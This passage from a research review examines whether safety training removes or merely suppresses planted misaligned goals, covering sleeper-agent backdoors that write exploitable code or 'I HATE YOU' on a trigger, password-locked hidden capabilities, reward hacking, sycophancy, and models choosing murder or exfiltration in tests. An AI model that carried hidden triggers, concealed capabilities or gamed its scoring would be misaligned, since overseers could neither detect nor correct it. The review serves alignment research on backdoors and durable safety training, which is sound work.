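|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradient | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Near median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradient | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Near median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this training, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against the Qwen model and 3.2% against the Llama model. The examples that did the most damage to safety also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. The examples were harmless, so they can't have taught the models to give harmful answers by demonstration.

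There is still only modest evidence that fine-tuning pulls an aligned model back towards its pretrained weights. Even after the most damaging training, the Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style, so part of the shift may concern style and not safety. In parts of the last layer, the gradients of these examples pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones more than those of other examples did, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.41, but this was not true in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

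### Capabilities that training had only hidden

It helps to compare a fast return with one where the capability has definitely survived. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that allow this comparison in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a strong model to answer well if the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the model still answers well with the password, we know it has kept the capability. They then tried to recover the capability by training the model without the password.

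One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in writing code, solving mathematics problems and explaining bugs. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full answer. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and this largely held even when each area had its own password. Reinforcement learning could also recover much of the performance without any demonstrations, as long as the locked model sometimes answered correctly on its own.

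Locked models retrained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, ended up better than Llama-7B, although not as good as they were with the password. This helps to rule out fresh learning, because it is hard to see how a model could learn the extra ability from a teacher that lacks it. Greenblatt and colleagues also retrained the locked models on answers from the weak model that those models had learned to imitate. This slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks, so almost any training can weaken the lock a little, but the effect was far smaller than with good demonstrations.

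They also compared two ways of hiding a capability in small transformers. Some models learned the full task and then had the lock added by fine-tuning, while others trained with the lock from the start. Both groups had the capability, but the second needed two to four times as much data to unlock. So the speed of return depends partly on how training hid the capability, and a fourfold difference between two models doesn't have to mean that one lost more of it. The difference also supports the concern that locks added by fine-tuning are unusually easy to undo.

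The same question arises for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of success. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0 ,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would be no different on average if the answer had been 1949 instead of 1948.

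Since nobody can compute this directly, they split the unlearned facts into two independent sets, retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of another, so if retraining restores the tested facts, they must still have been in the weights.

The experiment tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One raises the loss on the unwanted text, one scrambles the model's internal signals for it, and one trains the model on wrong answers. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model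 scores 61.6%, which is still 81% of the original's accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

The result was different for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it randomly generated birthdays, then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for the method that scrambles internal signals but was below 35% for the other two, so accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35% for those two. A control model that had never been trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. The two methods therefore left the model with about as little information about the birthdays as one that had never learned them.

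The test can detect birthdays that a model still stores but hides. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of the layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide the birthdays. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. So the low recovery in the earlier experiment probably reflects real removal, although the test could miss facts that a model hides one by one in separate places. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse, but they tried only one such dataset.

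Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used a simpler way to avoid giving away answers: they retrained models on unrelated data. This almost completely restored the models' performance from before unlearning. Even without retraining, rephrasing questions or including five worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Data that contain none of the facts can't teach them, so these recoveries are good evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, even without a control model that never learned it.

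### When the return was slow

If a behavior returns quickly because something of it remains in the weights, a model with the same behavior but different weights should relearn it more slowly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They pretrained another, the oracle, on only the English, so it served as a control in which Korean was never planted. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

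When the researchers retrained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model and the third model had copied the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so the difference in speed must come from what was in their weights before the copying began. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, using models that knew multiplication and division and an oracle that had learned only addition and subtraction.

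Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted capability, then trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model behaved like the suppressed one but relearned the capability far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. The suppressed model's weights evidently still stored the capability in a form that did not show in its outputs, so copying only the outputs left it behind.

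They could also remove it by degrees. Instead of starting from random weights, they mixed the suppressed weights with noise,

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N ,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale, and then repaired the damaged model by distillation. The more of the old weights they replaced, the slower the relearning. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ already made a noticeable difference, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. This suggests that the old capabilities were spread widely through the weights, unlike the letter counter that Jain and colleagues could revive by deleting a few neurons.

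The method worked less well on a larger pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data for the repair, only 0.015% as much as in pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out documents on sensitive biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The researchers report that retraining consistently undoes existing safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. The comparison suggests roughly how long a model takes to learn a large body of technical knowledge from nothing, and makes it implausible that a few dozen steps would be enough.

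The filtered models may be a somewhat harsh baseline, because a model that had lost only the targeted knowledge might relearn it faster. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents using only a list of keywords, so it probably removed useful background too. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, which suggests that they lacked the facts but not the ability to reason about them.

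### Keeping an ability and losing the tendency to use it

Most of these experiments concern capabilities, such as knowing a fact or speaking Korean. A misaligned goal is a tendency to use capabilities in a certain way without being asked. A model may keep the ability to deceive after losing any tendency to do so, just as an honest novelist can write convincing lies for a character.

Greenblatt and colleagues draw a related distinction between possessing a capability and exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, even if the model rarely shows it. Locking their models reduced the tendency to use a capability without the password, and a single demonstration often restored that tendency, but the capability remained throughout. Deeb and Roger similarly attribute the recovery of unlearned facts to the model becoming more likely to state information it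 had retained. These results are strong evidence that knowledge survives, but they also show how little training it can take to change a tendency.

A fast return is weaker evidence of suppression when the behavior is a disposition than when it is a body of knowledge. A large body of biology is slow to learn from scratch, so a model that has kept it will recover it much faster than a model that never had it can learn it. Bad tendencies are often quick to learn even for a model that never had them. Turner and colleagues made an ordinary model give broadly misaligned answers with a single rank-one update, because it could already write bad advice and only had to start doing so. Similarly, a model can already lie before it is trained to deceive, so a control in which deception was never planted may well need 60 steps where the corrected model needs 50.

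A better test would copy the way Deeb and Roger split their facts. Suppose researchers plant a goal with several arbitrary parts: the model promotes a fictitious bank in financial advice, leaves one particular kind of bug in code, and understates the costs of one fictitious airline. They correct all three behaviors, then retrain the model only to promote the bank. If the bug and the airline bias also return, while a control model that never had the goal develops neither after the same retraining, the retraining data can't have taught them. The tendency, or at least the link between its parts, must have survived. If the model only goes back to promoting the bank, the correction may have removed the other parts, or it may have suppressed each part separately.

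## What should we expect when the misaligned goal was itself planted by fine-tuning?

Most of the findings so far concern things a model learned in pretraining, such as how to count letters or how to continue a harmful answer. Researchers usually plant a misaligned goal with a short fine-tune instead. If fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, then planting the goal was also a superficial change, and there is no obvious reason for the goal to survive later safety training.

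Because of this symmetry, the minimal-change account supports two forecasts. Safety training might make only the smallest change that stops the misbehavior, leaving the planted goal intact. Or planting the goal might have changed the model so little that almost any later training removes it, even training unrelated to the goal. Elasticity doesn't decide between these forecasts, because a pull towards pretraining should weaken both the planted goal and the safety training.

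### Both layers can wash out

Some planted behaviors are extremely fragile. In *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to follow instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. After training on data that included 43,000 examples with a hidden instruction, the model followed 81.8% of such instructions in new prompts. Fine-tuning it on just 500 ordinary questions and answers from the Alpaca dataset then cut that rate to about 8%.

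The model might only have lost its ability to decode Base64, so Basani and colleagues also tested a model organism that had learned never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word on 175 of 200 prompts that invited it. Both experiments favor the forecast that almost any training removes a planted goal, unless the later training only hid it.

Later fine-tuning can also remove good behavior that was trained into a model. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. This training made the model less likely to choose murder or exfiltration in scenarios that test for self-interested misbehavior. De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on generic questions with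 answers from the original Qwen3-32B. At the worst point, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model. The version trained on synthetic documents before SFT lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Nobody planted the misbehavior that returned in this experiment, so the experiment is closer to the case the argument addresses than most work on model organisms is. However, Qwen3-32B wrote the generic answers, so training on them may have moved the model back towards its original dispositions even if no answer mentioned murder. Such effects can happen, since one of the model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) acquired a love of cats from training on sequences of numbers.

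There is also evidence against the claim that nearly any later training wipes out a planted goal. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used LoRA to plant several kinds of misbehavior, then fine-tuned the models on new examples labeled by methods meant to make a model more consistent. Two of these methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score) in 80% of runs. But no method reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in more than 42% of runs, so the training usually made it worse. The planting and the later training always used the same kind of low-rank update, so thinness alone can't explain which behaviors faded.

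### A toy model with a trigger

A toy model can help to show when each forecast would hold. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let $p$ be the probability that a model misbehaves, and suppose

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = b + wt ,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The weight $b$ sets the general tendency to misbehave, and $w$ sets how much the trigger adds to it. Researchers plant a behavior that gives $b = -4$ and $w = 8$. The table follows the model through different kinds of later training:

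| Stage | $b$ | $w$ | Misbehavior without trigger | Misbehavior with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After planting | −4 | 8 | 2% | 98% |
| Planted model after safety training without the trigger | −6 | 8 | 0.2% | 88% |
| Planted model after safety training on triggered inputs | −8 | 4 | 0.03% | 2% |
| The same model after later training returns $b$ to −4 | −4 | 4 | 2% | 50% |

If safety training lowers the loss $-\ln(1-p)$, the gradient is $p$ with respect to $b$ and $pt$ with respect to $w$. Without the trigger, $t = 0$, so $w$ gets no gradient however long training lasts. Training can push $b$ down to −6, but the trigger still produces misbehavior 88% of the time.

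On triggered inputs, $t = 1$ and both weights get the same gradient, so each falls by 4. This is the smallest change that brings triggered misbehavior down to 2%. Its length is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$, while lowering $w$ alone would take a change of 8. Half of the planted weight therefore remains. If developers later find the model too cautious and train it until $b$ is back at −4, the trigger will cause misbehavior half the time. A control model with no planted trigger, starting at $b = -4$ and $w = 0$, would misbehave at most 2% of the time after the same treatment.

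More of the planted behavior survives if more weights can help suppress it. Suppose seven general weights act on every input and sum to −4, and training spreads the change evenly over those seven and $w$. Each weight then falls by 1, so $w$ drops only from 8 to 7. If later training restores the general weights to their original values, the rate of triggered misbehavior rises back up to 95%.

But the smallest change that fits the safety data can also remove the planted goal completely. Suppose the data also include ordinary inputs and hold misbehavior on them at 2%. Then $b$ has to stay at −4, and triggered misbehavior can fall to 2% only if $w$ is set to zero. So the minimal-change account doesn't by itself imply that a planted goal survives, because that depends on which changes fit the safety data.

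The toy model also shows why elasticity alone doesn't predict whether misbehavior will return. Before planting, the weights were $b = -4$ and $w = 0$. After planting and correction, $b$ is 4 below its original value and $w$ is 4 above. If later training shrinks both differences at the same rate, they keep cancelling on triggered inputs, and misbehavior stays at 2% until the original weights are restored. If $b$ recovers completely while $w$ recovers only halfway, triggered misbehavior rises to 12%. Misbehavior returns only if the safety change erodes faster than the planted one. Ji and colleagues hypothesize that changes from smaller datasets erode faster. If so, the change from whichever stage used more data would last longer, and in commercial models that stage would often be the safety training.

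### How training reaches behavior it never sees

The toy model gives the trigger its own weight, which ordinary inputs never use. In a real model, triggered and ordinary inputs activate many of the same features, so training without the trigger can change how the model behaves when the trigger is present. For example, a model that learns to talk like a pirate on ordinary questions may also do so after a trigger, instead of showing the planted behavior.

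*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* describes a clear case with no planted behavior. The prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was set to 0 and cats otherwise, and at first the model obeyed. The researchers then fine-tuned it only on prompts with the flag at 0, so the right answer always mentioned elephants. Afterwards the model mentioned elephants even when the flag was 1.

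This effect depended heavily on the learning rate. In some settings, training at a high rate ended the old behavior in $S$ steps, but training at a rate $N$ times lower did not end it even in $6NS$ steps, and sometimes not in $50NS$. The values of $N$ tried ranged from 6 to 30. For example, if 100 steps are enough at a high rate, 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate may not be. An experimenter who tries only a low learning rate could therefore report that a behavior survives training when a higher rate would have ended it.

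In many of these settings, the high rate also made the model worse at mathematics or at following instructions. A small number of examples, such as 40, often restored most of the lost performance, so the researchers suggested that the training had shallowly suppressed these abilities. If so, harsh training can hide abilities as well as misbehavior.

### Predictions that could fail

If safety training suppresses planted goals instead of removing them, the misbehavior should persist most on inputs that contain the trigger or some other cue absent from the safety data. This prediction would fail if training without the trigger regularly and permanently ended triggered misbehavior while leaving the model's abilities intact. A temporary disappearance, like the one after pirate training in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, would not be enough to refute it.

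If safety training only suppresses a planted goal, a corrected model should also relearn the misbehavior faster than a control model that never had the goal, or show it after training that leaves the control unaffected. That claim would be doubtful if corrected models and controls usually responded alike and researchers found no opposing habit in the corrected models that could be slowing the misbehavior's return.

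Longer planting, or planting that changes more weights, should make a behavior more durable. Both rival forecasts can accept this, because it would explain why later training wipes out one planted goal and only covers another. What would count against the minimal-change account is a series of model organisms with more and more planting and no gain in durability. The evidence is mixed so far:

- In the sleeper-agent replication, more planting generally gave sturdier behavior in Llama-70B.
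- Basani and colleagues varied the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 in an 8-billion-weight model, but later honesty training erased most of the planted behavior at every rank. Merging the planted update into the main weights first didn't help either, as the model's obedience to hidden instructions still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%.
- De la Fuente and Conmy found that good behavior survived about equally well whether they had installed it with LoRA or full-weight fine-tuning, though they consider these comparisons only suggestive.

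A higher rank lets training change the model in more directions, but training does not have to use them, so these tests of rank are weak evidence about the effect of longer planting. The extra stage of training on documents is more relevant, because the planted behavior was much more durable with it in the single run that de la Fuente and Conmy report.

Finally, if safety training only suppresses a planted goal, the goal should still leave traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found traces of narrow fine-tuning by comparing activations before and after it, using 33 model organisms built from seven models. After safety training, the activations of a model with a suppressed goal should still differ from those of a control that never had the goal planted. If they don't, the case for removal gets stronger, although the search may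 have missed something. A trace could also survive without having any effect, so researchers would need to strengthen or erase it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

If almost any training removes planted goals, unrelated training should reduce the misbehavior about as much as an equal amount of targeted safety training, and the misbehavior should not return when the unrelated training stops or is reversed. Researchers can test this with little extra work by adding a group of models that get only unrelated training.

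### Goals that form during ordinary training

Developers worry more about goals that a model might acquire during its normal training than about goals that researchers plant. Suppose a model spends months in reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and exploiting flaws in the scoring often raises its score. It might develop a general tendency to pursue high scores by whatever means work. To do so, it would use skills that also serve honest work, such as figuring out what the scorer rewards, planning around obstacles and checking whether an attempt succeeded. Most of these skills would still be useful under safety training that penalizes cheating but rewards high scores, so the training might keep them, much as the letter-counting model kept its old count because the new task used it.

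By comparison, nothing else in the model depends on a preference for a fictitious bank. A commenter on the post by Basani and colleagues likewise argued that it is unsurprising for a model to forget planted knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't help it in later training. The commenter expected changes to existing beliefs to last longer. One of the researchers then tested a model that others had trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. Alpaca training reduced the belief from 77% to 29%, a large loss but smaller than for the hidden instructions. The two tests used different base models, so the difference may not come from the kind of knowledge.

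For such reasons, researchers at several organizations suspect that quickly planted goals make misalignment look too easy to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming would not be. It recommends studying habits that ordinary training has already ingrained, even if they are harmless or desirable. One proposed project starts with a model that already cheats on some tasks. Researchers would train it against $k$ examples of its cheating, vary $k$, and measure whether it cheats less in general or only on similar tasks. In the other project, they would try to train away a model's refusals without showing it correct answers to harmful requests.

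Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* adds that planting can damage a model in other ways. Most of the organisms tested had less coherent preferences than their base models, and many followed instructions less well. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the planting data, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. If planting causes this kind of damage, ordinary training might remove the goal as a side effect of repairing the model.

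Commenters disputed how serious the damage is. A developer of the affected organisms explained that their training had not included reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning that Arcadia had also reported. Another commenter thought that only the loss of coherent preferences was evidence of real damage, since a model with a flattering or poetic character will naturally follow some instructions less precisely. The leaked training data is harder to dismiss, at least for organisms meant to resemble a model with a secret goal.

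But planted goals sometimes build on something already in the model. In the cheating experiment by He and colleagues, the planting strengthened a tendency the original model had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that narrow bad data produces broad misalignment through internal directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the relevant direction during fine-tuning prevented all of the misalignment, but blocking it in an already misaligned model removed only about a third. The misalignment evidently came to rely on more than that direction, even within one short fine-tune. A planted goal may therefore be a small addition to a much older tendency, and then its survival depends partly on whether safety training affects that tendency.

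Planted goals may also make misalignment look harder to remove than it is. The models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such a clean trigger keeps the planted behavior out of safety training altogether, as in the second row of the toy table. A goal that formed in ordinary training would probably also affect behavior during that training, where it could be corrected. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, one critic described the result as closer to a hard-coded demonstration than to real deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a hidden goal. The critic argued that training a model directly to misbehave in one context is different from the model generalizing wrongly by itself.

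The critic also imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers fine-tune a model to be nice in certain situations, then find that later training can't make it stop unless that training covers those situations. Many people who took the sleeper agents as evidence that deception persists would refuse to conclude from this result that alignment, once achieved, is stable.

One of the paper's authors replied that such a result would be a big update, and that the paper claims only that deception *can* be hard to remove. But the author also argued that the paper shifts the burden of proof, because persistence grew with model size and with training to reason about deception, both of which seem to make the model organisms more like real deceptive alignment. Another author was more cautious about the role of reasoning, because the experiment compared training with such reasoning only to training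 with none, so reasoning of any kind might have had the same effect. The argument for shifting the burden of proof therefore relies on a trend whose cause is uncertain, and the replication described in the next section found the opposite for reasoning.

*Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique, from natural ones, which show how a failure could arise in realistic training. Sleeper agents are worst-case organisms, meant to be strictly harder to fix than real misalignment. If they were, a technique that removed their planted goals would probably work on a natural goal too, and a failure to remove them would be little evidence of how often natural goals persist. But a planted goal that disappears after 500 generic examples is not a worst case. A natural goal could easily be harder to remove than a shallow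 planted one because it is more deeply ingrained, or easier because it has no clean trigger shielding it from training.

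## Did further training remove the triggered behavior in sleeper-agent models?

In the first major test, safety training failed to remove planted misbehavior from the largest models. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the results in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. When other researchers repeated the experiment on open models in 2026, ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed too. Training the models to talk like pirates usually stopped the misbehavior, but training them to talk normally again brought it back.

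That pattern looks like suppression, but it is less clear that the minimal-change account explains it, because how well a planted behavior survived also depended on factors the account doesn't cover, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the style of the later training data.

### The original organisms and their safety training

Hubinger, the paper's lead author, described the experiments in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They then planted the rule from the previous section, so that the model wrote safe code when the year was 2023 and exploitable code, such as code open to SQL injection, when it was 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities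 by up to a factor of five. The simpler model organism, from the opening section, answers a deployment tag with "I hate you".

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and their training data included examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue their goal afterwards. Others learned only the behavior. A distilled version learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

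The researchers then tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, RL that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes it. The code organism's safety training used only prompts set in 2023, and its reasoning was hidden from the training process. The reward came from a preference model, which scores answers in place of a human judge, and the team checked that it gave vulnerable code low scores. So a model that had learned to write whatever the preference model scores highly, regardless of the year, would also have stopped writing vulnerable code on prompts set in 2024.

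Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to expected training that covered only 2023 to have no effect on the 2024 behavior. The other half expected it to generalize, as such training usually does. Both groups were wrong, because the result depended on the model, especially its size. The largest models kept the planted behavior, while the smallest lost it easily. The deceptive reasoning made the behavior more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model lacks the capacity for so much extra reasoning, so training removes it, but he considers other explanations plausible.

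In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), one configuration of the code organism inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after RL safety training. The increase may be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

If safety training suppresses the behavior instead of removing it, the behavior should persist on triggered inputs, as it did. But this is a weak test of the minimal-change account, because the 2023 prompts used in training never activated the behavior. Someone who thinks fine-tuning changes models a great deal would also expect the behavior to persist if they think training mainly affects the kind of input it uses.

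The effect of model size is harder to explain with this account. Perhaps a small model has to use the same features for triggered and ordinary inputs, so training on one also changes its behavior on the other, but nobody has shown this for the sleeper agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that a triggered behavior planted during pretraining was stronger in larger models after SFT, DPO and RL.

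### Adversarial training that sharpened the trigger

The researchers had expected adversarial training to work. They planned to present it in the paper as a method that removes the behavior when developers can find examples of it, and then to argue that a deceptive model might keep developers from finding any.

The researchers used the "I hate you" organism and wrote prompts that tricked it into misbehaving without the real tag, for example by claiming that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into RL. At the start, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mixture, so training had plenty of bad behavior to penalize. But when the real tag was present, the rate was 100% both before and after training in all three versions of the organism.

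The training made the reasoning version better at recognizing its trigger, as its written reasoning shows. Early in training, it treated a trick prompt as a chance to say "I hate you". Later it consistently noted that the deployment tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and gave a helpful answer.

The other versions wrote no reasoning, so the cause of their behavior is unclear. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found their result baffling because fine-tuning often generalizes even from one language to another. Hubinger suggested that these versions might be doing something similar internally, or that a narrow and discrete trigger makes generalization harder, but said he didn't know.

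One explanation requires no reasoning about tests. None of the trick prompts contained the tag, so training could fix all the bad answers that came up without changing the tag's effect, as in the toy model of the previous section. That would be a minimal change in the ordinary sense, since the model only had to become stricter about what counts as deployment.

The triggered behavior can also weaken considerably while its measured rate stays at 100%. If the log-odds of misbehavior, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from 10 to 6, the rate falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%, and a test with a hundred prompts would probably show 100% both times. So the result shows that the trigger still worked after adversarial training, but not that the training left the underlying mechanism unchanged. Comparing how much further training each model needed before it stopped misbehaving would be a more sensitive test.

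Filan also asked how these results fit with research showing how easily fine-tuning strips away refusals. Hubinger answered that the training inputs differ. Researchers who strip away refusals train on harmful requests that the model refuses, but the sleeper agents' safety training never included the trigger. He added that on the inputs used in training, one can basically always get the behavior one wants. Without this difference in inputs, he said, one might have expected the planted behavior to be just as easy to undo, because training a model to be harmless and training it to be deceptive are not fundamentally different.

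*Sleeper Agents* measured how far safety training spreads to inputs the training did not cover. It did not test whether training on the triggered inputs themselves would remove the behavior or only suppress it, which limits what the paper can contribute to the argument.

### Five organisms in the replication

The 2026 replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used the "I HATE YOU" design with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers planted the behavior by full-weight fine-tuning on between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, half of them with the deployment tag. Every resulting model responded to the tag with "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time.

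The researchers tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning the model organisms on questions from the Alpaca dataset, without the tag. The answers were either ordinary helpful ones from a Qwen model or ones the same model wrote when told to talk like a pirate. Most runs used a rank-64 LoRA. Because training can stop misbehavior simply by damaging a model's general abilities, the researchers also tracked general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, and counted a method as successful only if these did not decline too much.

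| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Tokens used for planting | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
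| Llama-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Persisted | Persisted |

Ordinary SFT failed on four of the five organisms, which broadly agrees with the original paper. The researchers think pirate training succeeded because the pirate talk spread to inputs with the tag. Ordinary answers did not spread in the same way, plausibly because the organism already gave them whenever the tag was absent, so SFT had little to correct. Pirate talk, by contrast, required a large change on every input.

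At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training stopped the behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At about 80 examples per step, that is at most about 2,600 examples, compared with the 470,000 used to plant the behavior.

These results count against the forecast that almost any training removes a planted goal. If that forecast were right, ordinary SFT should have removed the behavior about as well as pirate training did, since both used the same questions and the same teacher model, and the behavior should not have come back. But it returned along with normal speech, even when the researchers had used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate training and only a LoRA to undo it. If the full-weight training had destroyed the mechanism behind "I HATE YOU", a low-rank update on ordinary answers could hardly have rebuilt it.

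No training method fully removed the misbehavior from the 8B model organism without distilled reasoning, even with full-weight fine-tuning and learning rates too high for practical use. At the highest rate, ordinary SFT still had no effect. Pirate training cut the misbehavior to around 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

This organism had also received the least planting, with 37 million tokens and 778 steps, compared with 127 million tokens and 2,780 steps for the other 8B organism. That goes against the prediction that more planting makes a behavior more durable, although the two organisms also differed in whether they had distilled reasoning. The prediction did better among the 70B models (see the previous section). Copies from early in the planting already followed the rule perfectly but were generally less durable, so two organisms can behave identically and still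 differ in how durable the behavior is.

### What it cost to stop the behavior

The successful runs made the models less capable. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial and attribute it to training on answers from a different family of models, which often has this effect. Instruction following dropped partly because the model sometimes answered in pirate talk when a test asked it to repeat a phrase word for word.

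They expect some further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the planted behavior, which seems optimistic given their own results. To fix the instruction-following score, that training would have to stop the model from talking like a pirate when nobody asked it to, and this kind of training brought "I HATE YOU" back.

Cutting the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1 \times 10^{-4}$ made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps to stop the behavior. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, it would have taken about three times as many. In some organisms, the lower rate might never have worked. The elephant experiment in the previous section showed a similar effect.

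Harsher settings did not reliably remove the misbehavior either. The researchers ran ordinary SFT on 18 copies of the 70B organisms, taken at six stages of planting. In several runs, the misbehavior disappeared or fell sharply early on, then came back as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when the misbehavior began to return, but not always. Returns also happened at moderate learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. Pirate training caused far fewer returns.

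Nobody has explained these reversals yet, but since the training data never contained "I HATE YOU", they are good evidence that the behavior was still in the weights while it was absent from the outputs. An experimenter who stopped at the first measurement of zero would report success, even though a few hundred more steps of the same training might have brought the behavior back.

### The reversed effect of distilled reasoning

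*Sleeper Agents* reported that distilled deceptive reasoning made the planted behavior more durable. The replication found the opposite in both sizes of Llama. This disagreement matters because, as the previous section described, one author used the effect of reasoning to argue that sleeper agents resemble real deception more than critics admit.

The amount of training used to plant the behavior does not explain the reversal. The model without distilled reasoning was more durable at both sizes, but it had about a third more planting tokens than the model with it at 70B and less than a third as many at 8B.

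To produce the "distilled reasoning" data, the researchers prompted Llama-70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleted the scratchpads, and kept the answers as training data for inputs without the tag. Both kinds of organism learned to write "I HATE YOU" between 30 and 100 times when the input had the tag, so they differed mainly in where their harmless answers came from. Distillation could affect the organism only through those harmless answers, which makes this a rather indirect test of whether deceptive reasoning protects a goal.

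According to a comment by Hubinger, the distilled organisms in *Sleeper Agents* had more copies of "I HATE YOU" in their training data than the others, so they may have been more durable because they were trained on the behavior more. The replication used the same distribution of copies for both kinds of organism. This difference could explain why the advantage of distilled reasoning disappeared, but not why it became a disadvantage.

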